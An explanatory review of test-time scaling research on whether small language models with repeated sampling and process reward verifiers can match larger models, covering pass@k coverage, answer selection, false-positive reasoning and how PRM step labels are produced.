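# Whether Small Models With Process Reward Verifiers Can Match Larger Models Under Repeated Sampling

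## The question and the parts of the system

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can differ. Repeated sampling takes advantage of this variation by having the model attempt the problem many times. A verifier then judges the attempts, and the system submits one answer. Researchers call this a form of test-time scaling because it uses extra computation to answer a question instead of to train a larger model.

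Much of the interest in the method comes from the prospect that it can make up for a model's small size. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved more competition mathematics problems than Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model 135 times larger. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and the smaller model has 3 billion. It had a large budget of attempts, and a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores reasoning step by step, picked out the promising ones. The larger model had a single attempt at each problem.

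The label "3B" refers only to the size of the model that generates answers. The PRMs in that study ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so the PRM could be many times larger than the generator. Pairing a small generator with a larger PRM is still common. For example, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired a 1.5B generator with a 7B PRM.

Most of the evidence comes from a few sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH-500 has 500 competition-level problems from a larger collection called MATH, and *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) lists algebra, geometry, number theory and calculus among their subjects. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) recounts that these 500 remained in the MATH test set after researchers moved the other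 4,500 into training data. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest. Its two exams have a total of 30 problems a year, all with whole-number answers, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) combines them into one set. With only 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

### One problem followed through the system

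The method's best-known early test is in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the 2021 OpenAI paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues that introduced GSM8K. In one sample problem, a kennel has 3 German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and 2 Bulldogs, which each eat 3. The task is to find how much food the kennel needs for a week. The Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs 6, so the kennel needs 21 kilograms a day, or 147 a week.

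A 6B model, answering once, instead calculated 5 × 7 = 35 kilograms a week for the German Shepherd and 2 × 7 = 14 for the Bulldogs, then added the two to get 49. The first step is correct for one German Shepherd, and a later step could still have multiplied the result by three. The second step is wrong because the model multiplied the number of Bulldogs by the number of days and left out how much each Bulldog eats. The final step adds correctly but uses that wrong figure.

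The model that writes such attempts is the generator (many papers call it the policy model). To choose each token, it scores every possible next token, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and repeated attempts become essentially identical. Repeated sampling therefore needs a positive temperature. Cobbe and colleagues used 0 when a model had one guess and 0.7 when it had a hundred, and Liu and colleagues used the same two values. The large model's single attempt in both studies was therefore its most likely answer, not a random draw.

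A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt. An oracle verifier never errs. For the kennel problem, it could compare each final answer with 147 and reject the 49. This requires knowing the answer in advance, so it works for measuring a system on a benchmark but doesn't help with a new problem. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* that such a checker is unavailable at deployment. Proof checkers and test suites for computer code are the closest usable substitutes, though test suites are less reliable.

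Even comparing a solution with the known answer checks only its final answer, so it can miss errors in the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who uses 6 face masks a day. The model's solution contains the line "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and reaches the correct answer of 12 masks for two days. Benchmarks that grade final answers count this solution as a success.

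When no known answer exists, the verifier has to be a trained model. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a finished solution one score, an estimate of the probability that it is correct. It is trained on solutions labeled by whether the final answer was right. A good ORM would give the 49-kilogram solution a low score, but the score would not show where the solution went wrong.

A PRM scores each step of a solution, and training one requires judgements of individual steps, which people or automatic procedures can supply. Fadeeva and colleagues define a step's score as the probability that it is correct, given the steps before it. Suppose a PRM gave the three steps of the faulty solution scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives the probability that every step is correct, about 0.08. A sound four-step solution with 0.95 at each step would get about 0.81, so the system would submit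 its answer, 147. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) scores whole solutions by this product. Other researchers use the lowest, last or average step score.

In the actual experiment, the 6B generator with an outcome verifier did submit 147. A 175B model answering once multiplied each breed's daily ration by seven but left out the number of dogs, and answered 56. Cobbe and colleagues chose their printed samples partly for variety, so the kennel problem illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

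### Producing a correct answer and selecting it

A system can fail on the kennel problem because none of its attempts reaches 147, or because one does and the system submits something else. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes this as a product:

P(submitted answer is correct) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

The equation holds for any model because it is just the definition of conditional probability, applied to a system that can submit a correct answer only if one of its own candidates is correct. Over a benchmark, coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt among k. Selected accuracy is the share for which the submitted answer is correct. Dividing selected accuracy by coverage gives the success rate of selection on problems with at least one correct attempt. With an oracle, that rate is 100%,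 so selected accuracy equals coverage.

With real selectors, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) can be far higher than the accuracy of the selected answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 times on each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They also selected answers by majority voting, which submits the most frequent final answer, and with reward models. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing these accuracies by coverage shows that the share of covered problems answered correctly fell from 49% to 42%. The additional samples covered problems that the generator rarely solves, where the selector has to find the correct attempt among thousands of wrong ones.

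The verifier can affect both factors. It has no effect on coverage if it only ranks finished solutions, but if it guides the generator while a solution is still in progress, it changes which candidates are produced and can raise or lower coverage.

### What "match" can mean

On the Brown group's MATH problems, the 8B model with enough samples scored higher than GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, did with one attempt. But the 8B model's score was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct, while GPT-4o's was the accuracy of the single answer it gave. A user needs equal accuracy after one answer is selected from the samples, which the result does not establish for word problems. For formal proofs, coverage and selected accuracy are nearly equal because a proof checker can pick out a valid attempt.

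A small model may match a large one only by using more computation than the large one needs, so researchers compare systems at equal numbers of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). In such a comparison, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH, but that the 70B model was almost always the better use of computation on competitive programming.

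Ranking models by price can give a different order from ranking them by FLOPs, because companies set the prices. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues with five attempts at each, for a total of $10.80. GPT-4o solved 24.00% with one attempt at each, for $39. Whether an issue counted as solved depended on the benchmark's test suites.

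Comparisons also depend on what the large model is allowed to do. In most of them it answers once. Snell and colleagues, for instance, matched total FLOPs against a model about 14 times larger and gave the larger model no additional computation at test time. That is a fair test for someone with a fixed budget who must choose between many attempts by a small model and a single attempt by a large one. It does not show that the small model is as capable, because the large model could also sample repeatedly and use a verifier. Giving both models the same help is a harder test for the small model, and the earliest results already show how much it matters.

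### The first experiments

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6B model from the GPT-3 family on the GSM8K problems, stopping after two passes through the data because longer training made its solutions less varied. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the group trained a separate 6B verifier on these to predict which ones had reached the right answer. For each test problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest, a procedure now called best-of-N. The 6B model alone solved about a fifth of the problems. With the verifier, it slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model answering once, a gain the group equated with a 30-fold increase in model size.

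The 6B system matched the fine-tuned 175B model in selected accuracy, without an oracle, but it used more computation. If a model uses about the same number of operations per parameter for each token it writes or reads, then generating a hundred 6B solutions and reading each with a 6B verifier takes roughly seven times the computation of generating one 175B solution of the same length. The large model also regained most of its lead when it was given a verifier. Uesato and colleagues list the 175B generator with a verifier at 45.0% error, or 55% solved, and OpenAI described its 55% system as nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. The 6B system had only slightly beaten the fine-tuned 175B model.

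In the experiment, accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then began to fall. The group attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a wider search eventually finds. This is over-optimisation, which means selecting so strongly for a high score that the selection also favours the verifier's mistakes.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. *TinyGSM* (2023) later suggested the opposite, that extra parameters may be more useful in the verifier. Its 1.3B generator reached 81.5% on GSM8K with a verifier's help. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated, naively by their own account, that fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10^16 parameters to reach 80%. Part of TinyGSM's success came from a new training set written by GPT-3.5, so its score does not isolate the verifier's contribution.

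Those early verifiers learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested whether labels on individual steps would work better. They drew 96 solutions per GSM8K problem from a 70B generator and used a weighted vote, which picks the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score. The error rate was 14.8% with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM, compared with 22.3% for a plain majority vote. Among solutions with the right final answer, 4.4% contained a wrong step with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a difference well within the disagreement between human raters.

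One reason for the near tie is that the ORM had in effect learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. There was also little step data, only 1,560 annotated solutions.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same question with harder problems, a generator built on GPT-4, and about 800,000 step labels. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 held-out MATH problems. Best-of-N with the PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% with the ORM and 69.6% by majority vote, and the PRM's lead widened as the number of solutions grew. All three methods chose from the same solutions, so coverage was identical and the whole difference came from selection.

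The two reward models were not trained on comparable data. The ORM had about ten times as many solutions, and the PRM's training set favoured wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large PRM in place of human labellers and training the reward models they compared on the same solutions. Step labels led to better selection than outcome labels at every amount of data they tried. Neither they nor Uesato and colleagues compared a small generator with a large one, so their results don't show whether better selection can make up for a smaller generator.

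## How often repeated sampling produces a correct answer

Coverage sets the upper limit on what a small model can gain from repeated sampling. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging this over the problems in a benchmark gives the coverage.

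Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from samples. Making k attempts once and checking whether any is correct gives a noisy estimate. Putting the measured success rate into the formula gives one that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most later work uses. They draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k samples contains at least one correct one:

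pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 1 of 10 samples is correct, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simpler formula, with p set to 10%, gives 41%.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, Chen and colleagues found that their 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature for a 679-million-parameter model rose from 0.2 with one sample to 0.8 with 100, because higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which helps when only one has to be correct.

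### Coverage at up to 10,000 attempts

In 2024, Brown and colleagues extended these measurements to five tasks, with 10,000 attempts per problem on four of them. Two of the tasks used 128 random problems each, from GSM8K and MATH. A third, MiniF2F-MATH, has 130 problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The fourth was CodeContests, with 140 competitive programming problems. The fifth was SWE-bench Lite, where they stopped at 250 attempts per issue because each attempt is a whole session in which the model searches and edits a code repository.

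| Generator | Task | Coverage with fewer attempts | Coverage with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100 attempts) | 98.44% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |

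The SWE-bench result exceeded the best single-attempt score at the time, 43%. The share of problems Gemma-2B solved rose more than 300-fold, to 7.1%, but that is only 10 of 140 problems. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. Repeated sampling can multiply a small chance of success, but it does not help on problems where that chance is practically zero.

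In principle, a model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so it would eventually produce every correct solution. Coverage is therefore informative only at a practical number of attempts.

When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family produced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A sideways shift on a logarithmic scale means multiplying the number of attempts by a constant. If a small model needs 20 times as many attempts as a larger model from the same family to reach one level of coverage, it needs roughly 20 times as many to reach another. The small model is then the better choice only if each of its attempts uses less than a twentieth of the compute that the larger model uses per attempt.

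### Why some problems take so many attempts

A model's average success rate is a poor guide to its coverage. Iyengar shows this with the Brown group's MATH samples, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Coverage calculated from each problem's measured success rate is 61%.

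The difference comes from 44 of the 128 problems, which the model almost never solves. If we treat their success rate as zero, the other 84 have an average success rate of about 41%. Ten attempts solve nearly all of those 84, which make up only 66% of the set.

Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each solve 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time, and their success rates across the problems have a correlation of 0.80. Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 percentage points from dividing the attempts between them, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

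The hard problems also explain the shape of the coverage curve. Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula often fits it:

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Both a and b are negative, so coverage approaches 100% as k grows. The two MATH figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the table imply a b of about −0.54. At that value, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the negative logarithm of coverage by about 3.5. When coverage is high, this quantity is close to the share of problems left unsolved. The same curve would put the model's single-attempt score at 11%, far below the measured 27%, so a curve fitted to large numbers of attempts can be inaccurate for small numbers. The group describes these fits as less exact than the laws relating a model's performance to its training computation, and the formula fits MiniF2F-MATH poorly.

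On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This falls exponentially, much faster than the power-law decline in the average failure rate across many problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the spread of success rates across problems.

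Suppose the problems' success rates per attempt, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which equals 1/(k + 1). That is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem instead had the same average success rate of 50%, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 attempts.

In k attempts, a model will probably solve a problem if its success rate per attempt is well above 1/k and probably fail if the rate is well below 1/k. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with success rates below 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(s − 1) near p = 0, for some positive s, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−s) at large k. Under mild assumptions, they also proved the converse, that a power-law decline in the unsolved share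 implies this density near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law for large k.

Schaeffer and colleagues' data from the Pythia models' attempts at the 128 MATH problems support this explanation. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the success rates were concentrated near zero, as predicted. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had earlier fitted the Brown group's curves by assuming a similar spread of difficulty, with an exponent s of about 0.35. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts. Levi could also fit the curves by assuming that attempts at the same problem are correlated, so the problem-by-problem measurements are stronger evidence for the explanation than the shape of the average curve.

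Modelling the spread of problem difficulty has not clearly made coverage easier to predict. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues used this approach to estimate the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the usual relative error. But when Iyengar used 32 samples per problem to forecast coverage at up to 8,192 samples on MATH and CodeContests, a model of difficulty was off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fitted power law. One obstacle is that 32 samples are too few to distinguish a problem solved once in a thousand attempts from one solved once in a million.

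### Small and large models at equal computation

For a solution of the same length, a 70B model uses about nine times as much computation as an 8B model. Based on the lengths of the models' actual solutions, Iyengar estimates that one Llama-3-70B sample uses as much computation as 7.8 Llama-3-8B samples on MATH and 10.7 on CodeContests.

These ratios give a rough break-even point for hard problems. When success rates are low, the chance that at least one of m attempts is correct is about m times the chance for a single attempt. Eight attempts by the small model are therefore more likely to produce a correct answer than one by the large model if the small model's success rate is more than about an eighth of the large model's.

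Brown and colleagues found that the 8B Llama model outperformed the 70B one at equal FLOPs on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, at every budget. This advantage did not extend to CodeContests. Both models could sample repeatedly, so the three mathematics results are good evidence that small models can produce correct answers efficiently. However, the FLOPs cover only generation, and a real system also needs compute to run a verifier.

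Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, found a similar advantage with a different pair of models, but it narrowed as both models received more attempts. To compare the models as sources of training data, they drew three solutions from Gemma2-9B for every one from Gemma2-27B. On MATH, the smaller model's coverage was 11% higher with 3 samples against 1, and 6% higher with 30 against 10. On GSM8K, its advantage shrank from 8% to 1%. On a set of basic Python problems, the smaller model led at the low budget and the two were about level at the high one.

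The group also compared two Google models of undisclosed size by price. In August 2024, Gemini-1.5-Pro cost $10.50 per million output tokens and Gemini-1.5-Flash cost $0.30, so one Pro solution cost as much as 35 Flash solutions. Coverage on MATH was 61.1% with one Pro solution and 81% with 35 Flash solutions. Five Flash solutions, at about a seventh of the Pro solution's price, reached 69%.

These coverage figures depend on having the known answers. In their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues used those answers to discard wrong solutions, and models trained on the remaining Gemma 9B solutions generally did better than models trained on the 27B ones. Before filtering, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions had wrong final answers. When they kept every solution, or used a language model as the judge to filter them, the 27B data produced slightly better models. Flash kept its advantage over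 Pro in both cases, so removing the known answers does not always favour the larger model.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Checking only final answers lets faulty reasoning through. In one MATH problem that Bansal and colleagues print, the task is to find the probability that the numbers on three dice have a product of 180. The only possibility is one 5 and two 6s, which can appear in three orders, so the probability is 3/216, or 1/72. A model's solution wrongly gives the numbers as 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, but still arrives at 1/72 because it lists only three of their six possible orders.

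Members of the group read 50 solutions with correct final answers from each Gemma model. The share with faulty reasoning was 7% higher for the 9B model than for the 27B model on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. These differences amount to only a few solutions, but an automatic check of 500 solutions showed the same trend. Some of the smaller model's advantage in coverage may therefore come from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

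Guessing is a more serious problem for very weak models. Pythia-160M solves 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt but 57% with 10,000, so many of its successes may be lucky guesses. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the same 128 problems, using a baseline that ignores the problem and submits the k most frequent answers in the MATH training set. With up to 1,000 attempts, all the Pythia models did worse than this baseline. The paper also examined ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the correct answer and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

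Stronger models do better than guessing. At 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a coverage of 97%, compared with 73% for the list of common answers. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 common answers reached 91%, so most of the model's advantage over guessing came from its first ten attempts. The comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because its samples often repeat answers, unlike the list. Guessed answers also include no reasoning for a PRM to judge, while some of the model's later correct answers may come with sound reasoning.

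On easier problems, most correct answers have sound reasoning behind them. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the answer check accepted, and 96 were valid. Among problems the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid and one had faulty reasoning. The other three were for a problem whose benchmark answer is wrong. The problem asks for a gambler's average loss over three races, which is $3.50, but the answer key lists $3. The 8B model received credit for reaching $3, but the 70B model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so it fell short of full coverage.

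Faulty reasoning is more common when correct answers are rare. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva model, examines solutions that were the only correct sample for their problem. It classes 24% as false positives and reports minor mistakes in another 16%. These solutions were deliberately chosen as the most doubtful cases. Of the problems with at least one correct sample, 90% had more than one.

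In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions to problems from MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. They counted a solution as flawed if it left out essential steps, even if nothing in it was false. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. On AIME, this share was lower for the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct than for the larger, general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. The study did not include models that write long reasoning before they answer.

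The same readers compared pass@N with best-of-N on AIME. Pass@N was far higher when solutions were judged by their final answers, which would normally suggest that the reward model had missed many correct solutions. The gap was much smaller when only solutions with sound reasoning counted. Part of the gap in final-answer accuracy is therefore due to a shortage of sound solutions, not poor selection. This affects PRMs in particular, because a PRM that judged every step correctly would give the dice solution a low score, so its selected accuracy could fall short of coverage.

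Coding tasks have a related problem, since programs can pass a test suite and still be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that these errors limit what resampling can achieve.

A dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a model has led several groups to try to build a stricter measure than pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after such training. In such comparisons, the trained model usually leads at small k and the original model at large k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that, on problems with numerical answers, scores at large k increasingly reflect chance. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. With τ at 10%, a problem with one correct answer in 1,000 attempts no longer counts. This excludes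 most lucky guesses, but also the rare sound solutions that a good verifier might find.

A language model can also be used to check the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if a judge model also approves the steps. On this measure, many of the original model's successes at large k no longer counted. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) corrupted the reasoning and the final answer of solutions separately and found that the judge's verdict depended largely on the final answer. CoT-Pass@K did separate sound from unsound solutions by the older model in the original experiment, but it adds almost nothing to pass@k for current models.

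## How process reward models are trained and how accurate they are

To train a PRM, researchers need solutions with labeled steps. People or a language model can label the steps. A language model does this either by trying to finish the solution from each step or by reading the step and judging it. These methods measure slightly different things, so the meaning of a PRM's scores depends on how its training data was labeled.

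### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues released their human labels as a dataset called PRM800K, which covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was not, and neutral if it was ambiguous, as when a suggestion was poor but technically valid. They trained the PRM only on steps up to and including the first wrong one.

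The group showed labellers wrong solutions that its best PRM so far had scored highly, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way worked as well as labelling about 2.6 times as many solutions chosen at random.

Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an estimate that about 20% of the human labels in PRM800K are incorrect.

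### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label solution steps without human labellers. From a given step, a language model makes N attempts to complete the solution, called rollouts, and a program counts the K rollouts that end in the known answer. The step's soft label is the fraction K/N. Its hard label is "correct" if at least one rollout succeeds and "incorrect" otherwise.

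Suppose a model is working on the kennel problem, whose answer is 147. In its first step, it correctly calculates that the three German Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day. Six of eight continuations from there reach 147, so the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is "correct". In its second step, the model wrongly multiplies the two Bulldogs by seven days to get 14 kilograms a week. Seven of the eight continuations from there build on this mistake, but one corrects it and reaches 147. The soft label falls to 0.125, but the hard label is still "correct".

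The opposite error can also happen if a weaker model fails in all eight continuations from the valid first step, because the hard label would then be "incorrect".

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rollout label estimates the chance that a solution will reach the correct answer, while a PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is right. The chance of reaching the correct answer also depends on which model writes the continuations.

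Sampling only a few continuations per step makes the labels noisy. If a model has a 10% chance of finishing correctly from some step, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. A hard label, which counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds, would then be positive 57% of the time and negative 43% of the time, whether or not the step is valid.

A more capable model does not necessarily give better labels, because it can recover from more errors in the solutions it continues. When *Athena* (2025) continued solutions with a 7B model trained to reason at length before answering, more than 98% of the steps were labeled "correct".

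Rollout labels are still good enough to train a PRM that helps choose answers. A Mistral-7B model trained by reinforcement learning with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM solved 84.1% of GSM8K and 33.0% of MATH. When the PRM also selected among the model's solutions, these figures rose to 89.1% and 43.5%.

### Judge models and a test of all three sources

A judge model labels each step as correct or incorrect. Its labels do not depend on whether any model can finish the solution, but their accuracy depends on the judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a 32B judge to label steps in a task where a model searches for documents to answer a question. When the researchers labelled 50 of the model's attempts by hand, they agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps. In a separate check, the judge and a stronger model agreed closely on steps that gave an answer, but barely more than chance on intermediate reasoning steps,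 which made up only a tenth of the sample.

Researchers often compare PRMs trained on different labels using *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution. The benchmark includes only solutions on which three experts agreed, a rule that excluded about 30%.

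A PRM has to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Its score, called F1, combines its accuracy on faulty solutions, a, with its accuracy on sound ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A PRM that approved every step would have an accuracy of 100% on sound solutions and 0% on faulty ones, for an F1 of 0.

Rollouts become less reliable on harder problems because a rollout that reaches the right answer through a wrong step still counts as a success, and such solutions are more common there. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

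Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7B model on labels from each source. They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection among responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, averaging the best-of-8 results over seven benchmarks.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
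| Rollouts (the group's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (same 860,000 solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels led to by far the best error detection, with the least data. The cleanest comparison is between labels from the group's own rollouts and labels from the judge, since both sets cover the same solutions. The judge's labels led to better error detection, mainly on the olympiad problems. The PRM trained on rollout labels recognised only 54% of error-free Omni-MATH solutions as error-free, compared with 95% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This gap would be expected if many valid steps in hard problems had been labelled "incorrect" because no continuation reached the right answer.

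In best-of-8, the PRM trained on labels from the group's own rollouts did slightly better than those trained on the judge's labels or human labels. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, and rollouts estimate the chance of reaching a correct one. The test doesn't penalize a PRM for missing a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer, so a PRM with a low ProcessBench score may still be useful for selecting solutions. However, none of the four PRMs beat a plain majority vote, which reached 66.2%.

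The best way to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution also depends on what the labels mean. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that the step is valid. If each already estimates whether the whole solution will reach the correct answer, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum of the step scores worked best for those trained on human or judge labels.

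### Filtering out unreliable labels

To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A PRM trained on only that 40% detected errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

The group used the same filter on a larger dataset to train its released models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The models scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. Their best-of-8 accuracy was 67.6% and 69.3%. Coverage was 74.7%, so the 72B PRM recovered 3.1 of the 8.5 points between majority voting and perfect selection. A 72B ORM reached 68.9%, so scoring individual steps added little to final-answer accuracy at that size.

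*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned rollouts into labels by dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and labelled the step correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. In the kennel example, the rate drops from 0.75 to 0.125, a ratio of 0.17, so the wrong step is labelled incorrect. The PRM's F1 was 75.2 with this method, compared with 73.2 with hard labels and 72.3 when the ratio had to be at least 1.

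Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench score in a September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. That paper's own method, trained with less step-level data, scored higher on the MATH portion.

A proof checker can also supply the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean and labels the step incorrect if Lean rejects the line. Translation errors can make these labels wrong. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean line names the relevant theorem in a form Lean does not accept, so the step is labeled incorrect.

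The method also defines errors more strictly than ProcessBench does. It marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. A PRM trained on the stricter labels may flag a true but unjustified step and lose points on ProcessBench. The paper suggests that this probably explains most of its PRM's shortfall on the benchmark but reports no direct test.

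*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes two other benchmarks. PRMBench labels each step with specific types of error, and MR-Ben extends the task to seven subjects, including physics, medicine and code.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A conventional PRM outputs only a number for each step, but a generative PRM first writes an analysis of the step and then gives a verdict, usually "yes" or "no". The probability it assigns to "yes" is the step's score. Because the analysis varies between runs, a system can also run the verifier several times and average the scores.

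An ordinary language model can check each step of a solution without further training, but not reliably. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a few words in the instructions could shift a model's F1 score by three or four points. Some models tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

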